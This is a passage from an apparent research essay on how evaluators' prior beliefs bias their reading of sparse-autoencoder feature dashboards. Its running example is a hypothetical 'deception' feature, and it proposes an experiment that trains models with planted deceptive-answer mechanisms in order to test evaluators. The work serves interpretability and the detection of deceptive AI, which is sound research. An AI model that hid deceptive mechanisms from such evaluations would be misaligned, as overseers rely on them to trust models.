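In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023), Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues asked 80 people online about 16 pairs of variables, such as phone screen time and sleep. Half first tilted a line to show the trend they expected and moved a slider to show how uncertain they were, then saw a scatterplot next to their prediction. The other half saw only the scatterplot. Everyone then described what they thought the true relationship was.

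The team generated each scatterplot from a known relationship, so it could mark the answers right or wrong. Half the pairs had no relationship. Most plots had only nine points, and six of the 16 gave a misleading impression of the true relationship.

People who stated an expectation first were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the control group. Of the relationships they reported, 47.2% were still false, compared with 53.5% for the control group. The paper's headline figures of 21% more correct answers and 12% fewer false discoveries express these differences relative to the control group. Stating an expectation added almost no time, since both groups took about 53 minutes.

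It is unclear how much of this benefit would carry over to dashboards. Koonchanok's team set the true relationships to match the average beliefs of 40 other people, so a participant who relied on common knowledge would usually be right. If evaluators share a false belief about deception features, stating it first could strengthen the error. The participants who stated an expectation were also the only ones who saw it displayed beside the data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of stating it from the effect of seeing it.

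There were signs of anchoring, in which people stick too closely to their first answer. Participants who had stated an expectation were less willing to trust the larger samples of 40 points, although each person saw only two. One wrote of a large sample that didn't match their belief, "I think that the sample is wrong in some sense."

Even if stating a belief before viewing a dashboard did not help evaluators read it more accurately, it would leave a useful record. Suppose an evaluator reports a 0.86 chance that feature 4127, the invented "deception" feature, causes lies. Readers could check whether that evaluator had started at 0.80 or at 0.20.

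### Hiding the label until the reader has judged the panel

A dashboard could show feature 4127 under a code and record the evaluator's judgement before revealing the feature's label, "deception". The evaluator could then revise the judgement, but the dashboard would keep both versions. This would take little time, though somebody else would have to choose the features, because an evaluator who finds a feature by searching for "deception" already knows its label.

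The evidence for replacing names with codes is indirect. Readers' ratings of "Variable A" and "Variable B" suggest that a code would not make evaluators cautious. A code also does little for people who already know the name it stands for, as Dowling and Graham suspected was the case with clinicians and the numbered personality scales.

Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test suggests that people can judge SAE features without labels, but it did not compare labelled with unlabelled features. Readers may also name a feature themselves once they see the examples.

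A stricter version would also hide the example passages at first. The evaluator would start with a chart of "feature F" against "behaviour B" and estimate how closely they are related, which can be done without knowing what either one is. The examples would come next and the label last. The names should eventually be shown, because background knowledge can help an evaluator notice a fault, as the rearranged names in the 2020 survey suggest.

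### Mixing the real panel with decoys

In a police line-up, a witness has to pick out the suspect from a group of otherwise innocent people. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, applied the same idea to charts. An analyst generates fake data sets in which the pattern of interest is absent, plots them the same way as the real data, and asks someone who has not seen the real plot to pick the odd one out.

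The idea was already in use in 1954, when Scott and colleagues wanted to know whether a model of how galaxies cluster would produce a realistic photograph of the sky. Their assistants used tables of random numbers to place about 2,700 fictitious galaxies, then drew the result by hand to compare it with a real photographic plate.

nullabor's *The line-up protocol*, a help page for a statistics package, sets the default at 20 plots, so a viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. Several viewers make the test stronger. If ten people each see the real plot among fresh decoys, and three of them pick it, the probability of at least that many lucky guesses is:

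1 − (0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ + 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸) ≈ 0.012

*Bringing Visual Inference to the Classroom* (2020) matches each step of a line-up to a step of an ordinary hypothesis test, with the plot in place of the test statistic. Unlike an ordinary test, a line-up does not require the analyst to specify a pattern in advance. Buja and colleagues argue that this is legitimate because viewers search the decoys in the same open-ended way, so the calculation includes their false alarms.

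Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) compared line-ups with conventional tests in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*. Human viewers sometimes did better than the tests, according to Koonchanok and colleagues' summary. In a related exercise, the Rorschach protocol, viewers see only decoys. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) write in *Graphical inference for infovis* that this exercise is meant to help analysts calibrate their sense of uncertainty.

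The choice of decoys determines what a line-up tests. *Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) shows six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, one real and five simulated as if neighbouring areas were unrelated. Picking out the real map is evidence that deaths are related across space, but it does not show why. Koonchanok's team warns that decoys can also be too simple. Shuffling often destroys structure present in real data, so the real plot can stand out for an uninteresting reason.

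Feature 4127 could face several different line-ups:

| Decoys | What picking the real panel would support |
|---|---|
| The same panel with the "misleading" marks shuffled between transcripts | The feature's activity is related to misleading answers |
| Panels for other features that are active equally often | The relation is closer than it is for a typical feature |
| Panels from an untrained copy of the model | The model learned something that affects the panel |
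| Results of equally large edits in random directions | Editing this feature has an unusual effect on the output |

Only the last of these involves an intervention, and it would still not show that the unedited model relies on the feature. The first could also mislead if all the dishonest transcripts came from one role-playing exercise, because shuffling would break up that group.

Research on model internals already uses parts of this method. The experiments with untrained models and partly random SAEs included decoys, but used calculations or language models instead of people to judge them. The annotators who found patterns in random directions of BERT took something close to a Rorschach test. A full line-up would take more work, since each real panel needs 19 convincing decoys and evaluators who have never seen it.

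### Showing comparable cases

Another safeguard adds a chart of cases that are similar in most respects but lack the supposed cause. Kaul, Borland and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals*, built a tool that does this automatically. In one of their examples, criminal defendants with a high score for risk of violence were more likely to be re-arrested within two years, so the score seemed to matter. The tool then separated out the low-scoring defendants who otherwise resembled the high scorers. Their re-arrest rate was close to that of the high scorers, which suggests that other characteristics explained most of the difference.

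Kaul's team gave 15 people the tool with this extra group and 15 people a version without it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that one variable influenced another. For weak influences, their average confidence was 3.26 with the extra group and 4.32 without it. For strong influences, confidence was similarly high with both versions. When people who had used the version without it repeated a weak example with the extra chart, their confidence fell from 5.33 to 3.13.

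These results show that people noticed the extra chart and responded to it sensibly, but not that they identified true causes, because Kaul's team classed an influence as weak when the two similar groups had similar outcomes, which is what the chart displays. The usefulness of the extra group also depends on the quality of the match, which can't account for characteristics that nobody recorded.

One weak example, about the dates on which US states began their COVID-19 lockdowns, did not fit the pattern, because the extra chart did not significantly reduce confidence. Kaul and colleagues suggest that participants found it hard to set aside what they already knew about the pandemic. If so, the safeguard may be least effective when readers have strong beliefs. But confidence was already low in both groups, which left little room for it to fall.

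Wang, Borland and Gotz (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference*, tested accuracy with 32 people. Participants answered causal questions significantly better with the extra charts, but took 232 seconds on average instead of 131. Their accuracy in predicting how changing one variable would affect another did not differ significantly across the three displays, although the extra charts did better in a direct comparison with a single chart. The researchers checked these predictions against held-out data, not a real intervention. Some participants felt that the extra chart could "muddy the waters".

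Suppose that 60% of answers are misleading when feature 4127 is active and 20% when it is not. If the figure were 55% among inactive cases that match the active ones in topic and instructions, most of the apparent effect would come from the topic and instructions. Researchers who study a model can also rerun the same transcript with only the feature changed, which researchers who study defendants cannot do. Comparing matched cases is still a quick first check, and it uses the model's ordinary behaviour, which an edit may disturb.

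### Warning readers about a disagreement

*Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* proposes that software compare a reader's prior with the association in a chart and flag large disagreements. On a scale from 0 to 1, an evaluator whose prior for feature 4127 was 0.8 would get a warning if the panel showed an association of 0.3. The proposal is untested and requires collecting priors in advance, which may be unrealistic, according to the paper. The paper also warns against giving the data too much weight and human knowledge too little.

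A warning of this kind could be absent when evaluators most need it. In the scatterplot interviews, people looked for faults when a chart contradicted their beliefs and were less critical when it agreed. An evaluator who already believes that feature 4127 causes lying would get no warning on seeing a strong association between the two, although this is when they are least likely to think of other explanations. It might be better to ask evaluators for an alternative explanation every time. The comparison is also imperfect, because a strong association and a low causal prior can both be right, as with ice cream sales and shark attacks.

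The closest test is a second experiment by Koonchanok and colleagues, in which all 120 participants stated their expectations first. One group then saw points far from their prediction coloured red, and another saw a shaded band showing the uncertainty in the sample. Neither group was significantly more accurate than people who saw a plain scatterplot.

A warning about what the chart cannot show may work better. Xuan and colleagues built a chat assistant for the credit card charts described earlier. When someone asked a question that people could not answer from a chart, the assistant said so, explained why and offered a suitable chart. This significantly improved people's ability to recognise unanswerable questions with both chart types tested. In the interviews, an earlier version that only supplied another chart had not reliably corrected people's mistakes. A dashboard could include a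 similar warning next to feature 4127's histogram, stating that the histogram contains no information about the feature's effect on output.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

The strictest check on readers is to have them predict what a change will do before a researcher makes it. A wrong prediction counts as a failure, however plausible the reader's explanation of the feature.

Researchers have tried this on the internals of image models, after first giving people an easier task. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures made by feature visualisation and 92% with ordinary photographs.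 Experts did not do significantly better than lay people.

The next experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), added an intervention. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' heads, covering the head should reduce its activation more than covering the grass. The 323 participants were recruited online, and each saw one type of reference picture or none. The two lead researchers also did the task.

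| Help available | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| No person: a rule that keeps the main object visible | 63% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The visualisations helped a little, but not clearly more than simpler pictures, even though their supporters had expected them to isolate what causes a unit to respond. The two researchers did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

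Participants without any help scored 60%. They knew nothing about the unit, but their prior beliefs could have let them guess that a network trained on photographs responds to prominent objects. A test of predictions therefore needs a group that sees no panel, because researchers could otherwise mistake a good general guess for an understanding of the display.

Zimmermann and colleagues changed the image and measured the unit's response. A mechanism claim about feature 4127 is about how the feature affects the answer, which researchers can test by changing the feature and measuring the answer. The output scores described earlier test this automatically by having a language model use a feature's label to predict how amplifying the feature will change the text.

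*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill in AI agents. Ten agents searched for the feature that best matched a given concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, among about 131,000 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They could write test passages and see which features became active. The team scored each chosen feature on how well it distinguished examples of the concept from similar texts, and on how strongly amplifying it brought the concept into the model's output, compared with an equally large edit in a random direction.

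The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for distinguishing the concept, close to the 98.92 for expert-selected features. For steering, the best agent scored 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements. The agents selected features and did not predict the results of interventions, so this study does not directly follow up the occlusion test. The agents could also measure only activations while searching, whereas some of the experts' features came from public collections made for steering. But the results again show that a feature can be an excellent indicator of a concept and still be a poor way to change the output.

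### An experiment with planted mechanisms

To test whether causal priors distort how people read dashboards, researchers need features whose effects they know. They could train a set of models to give false answers in certain situations, so that one known direction in the activations switches this behaviour on. They would also need control features that are active in the same situations but have no effect on the answers. Researchers would have to use interventions to confirm what the direction and the control features do, and to search for other routes to the same behaviour.

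Each evaluator would see panels for equal numbers of causal and non-causal features. The researchers would give each panel one of three names at random:

- A suggestive label, such as "deception", which fits what activates the feature but could make readers assume an effect.
- A neutral code, such as "F-4127".
- A misleading label, such as "punctuation in lists", which does not fit the feature at all.

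Randomly assigning names to panels would avoid a problem with the chart experiments, where each prior belief was tied to a topic. The same panel would appear under different names, so only the name could explain a systematic difference in how people read it. Some panels should omit the example passages, because ten passages about swindles would suggest deception under any name.

The association between the feature and false answers would vary from none to strong. The researchers should make strong associations more common among the causal features, in proportions they choose, so that they could calculate each panel's likelihood ratio and work out what a perfect reader would conclude. A second set of panels should come straight from standard SAE tools, because the researchers can't use panels built to be informative to measure how informative ordinary dashboards are.

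The researchers would first measure each evaluator's prior beliefs by asking how likely it is that a feature with a given name causes false answers. Koonchanok's results suggest that stating a belief may itself change how people read a chart. The questions should therefore come about a week before the evaluators see the charts, mixed with other questions, and one group should skip them. The same evaluators should also read a few ordinary charts, such as horsepower against car price, as a benchmark for the effect of their beliefs.

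For each panel, evaluators would estimate the association between the feature and false answers, give a probability that the feature causes them, and decide yes or no whether it does. They would then predict how the rate of false answers changes when researchers amplify the feature or switch it off. The estimate of the association would test whether beliefs change how people read the chart, while the other answers would test what they conclude about the model.

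The participants should include people who assess AI models for a living. Language models could take the same test, but as a separate group, because their errors may differ from people's.

### Separating sensitivity from response bias

The number of correct answers would not be enough to reveal the effect of a label. Call it a hit when an evaluator says "cause" for a causal feature, and a false alarm when they say "cause" for a non-causal one. Suppose the results were as follows, with invented numbers:

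| | Suggestive label | Neutral code |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Correct overall | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Response bias | −0.46 | 0 |

Evaluators are right 70% of the time in both conditions, but they make different mistakes. Sensitivity measures how well they tell the two kinds of feature apart. Response bias measures how ready they are to say "cause" regardless of which kind they are looking at. The standard formulas are:

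sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 0.5 at 0, larger proportions positive and smaller ones negative. With the suggestive label, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.45) is −0.126. The sensitivity is 1.036 + 0.126, or 1.16, and the bias is −½ × (1.036 − 0.126), or −0.46. A negative bias means evaluators lean towards saying "cause". With the code, the two z values are 0.524 and −0.524, so the sensitivity is 1.05 and the bias is 0.

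In this example, the label makes evaluators more willing to call any panel causal but hardly affects their ability to tell causal panels from non-causal ones. If 50 evaluators each judged 20 causal and 20 non-causal panels in each condition, and all their judgements were independent, the standard error would be about 0.04 for the difference in bias and 0.09 for the difference in sensitivity. The bias of −0.46 would be clear, but the 0.11 gap in sensitivity could easily be due to chance.

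Evaluators can have good reasons to lean towards answering "cause". If features labelled "deception" were more likely to cause false answers, evaluators should take that into account. They might also lean that way on purpose because missing a dangerous mechanism is worse than raising a false alarm, but then they should lean just as much when the panel shows a code instead of a name. To separate these cases, the researchers would tell half of the evaluators that the names were assigned at random and that half of the features are causal. For those evaluators, the name carries no information about cause, so it should not affect their answers.

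### What each view predicts

The four views predict different results:

| View | Effect of the suggestive label, compared with a code | Other results that would support the view |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs distort the reading | More hits and more false alarms, especially among evaluators with high priors for that label | Estimates of the association shift as well, and the effect continues after evaluators learn that the names are random |
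| The comparison with charts fails | No consistent lean in either direction | Evaluators' priors predict how they read the ordinary charts but not how they read the feature panels |
| Relying on priors is correct reasoning | A lean of the size that Bayes' rule gives for each evaluator's own prior | Estimates of the association stay accurate, and the lean disappears after evaluators learn that the names are random |
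| The pictures are weak evidence | Little difference | Even a perfect reader does poorly on the standard pages, and believers and sceptics make the same mistakes |

The misleading label, "punctuation in lists", would help interpret the first row. If evaluators missed causal features with that label even when the examples were plainly about swindles, they would be relying on the label more than on the examples. If they ignored it but followed the label "deception", labels would matter mainly when they fit the examples.

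The results could support more than one view. If a perfect reader did poorly on the standard pages and labels also made evaluators too ready to see causes, that would support both the first view and the last. The second view would be right about codes but wrong about labels if evaluators' priors predicted their readings only when the panel had a familiar name.

Researchers could also use the experiment to test the safeguards fairly, by adding each one to some of the panels and comparing the changes in sensitivity and bias. Hiding the label should reduce bias if the first view is right, but it can't add information to a weak panel. Adding intervention results could raise sensitivity even if evaluators' beliefs stayed the same.

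Its main weakness is that the mechanism is planted. A direction researchers build into a model may be simpler than anything ordinary training produces, and the false answers may be only learned reflexes of the kind Smith and colleagues describe. Evaluators who read panels about such a model correctly might still misread panels about strategic deception.
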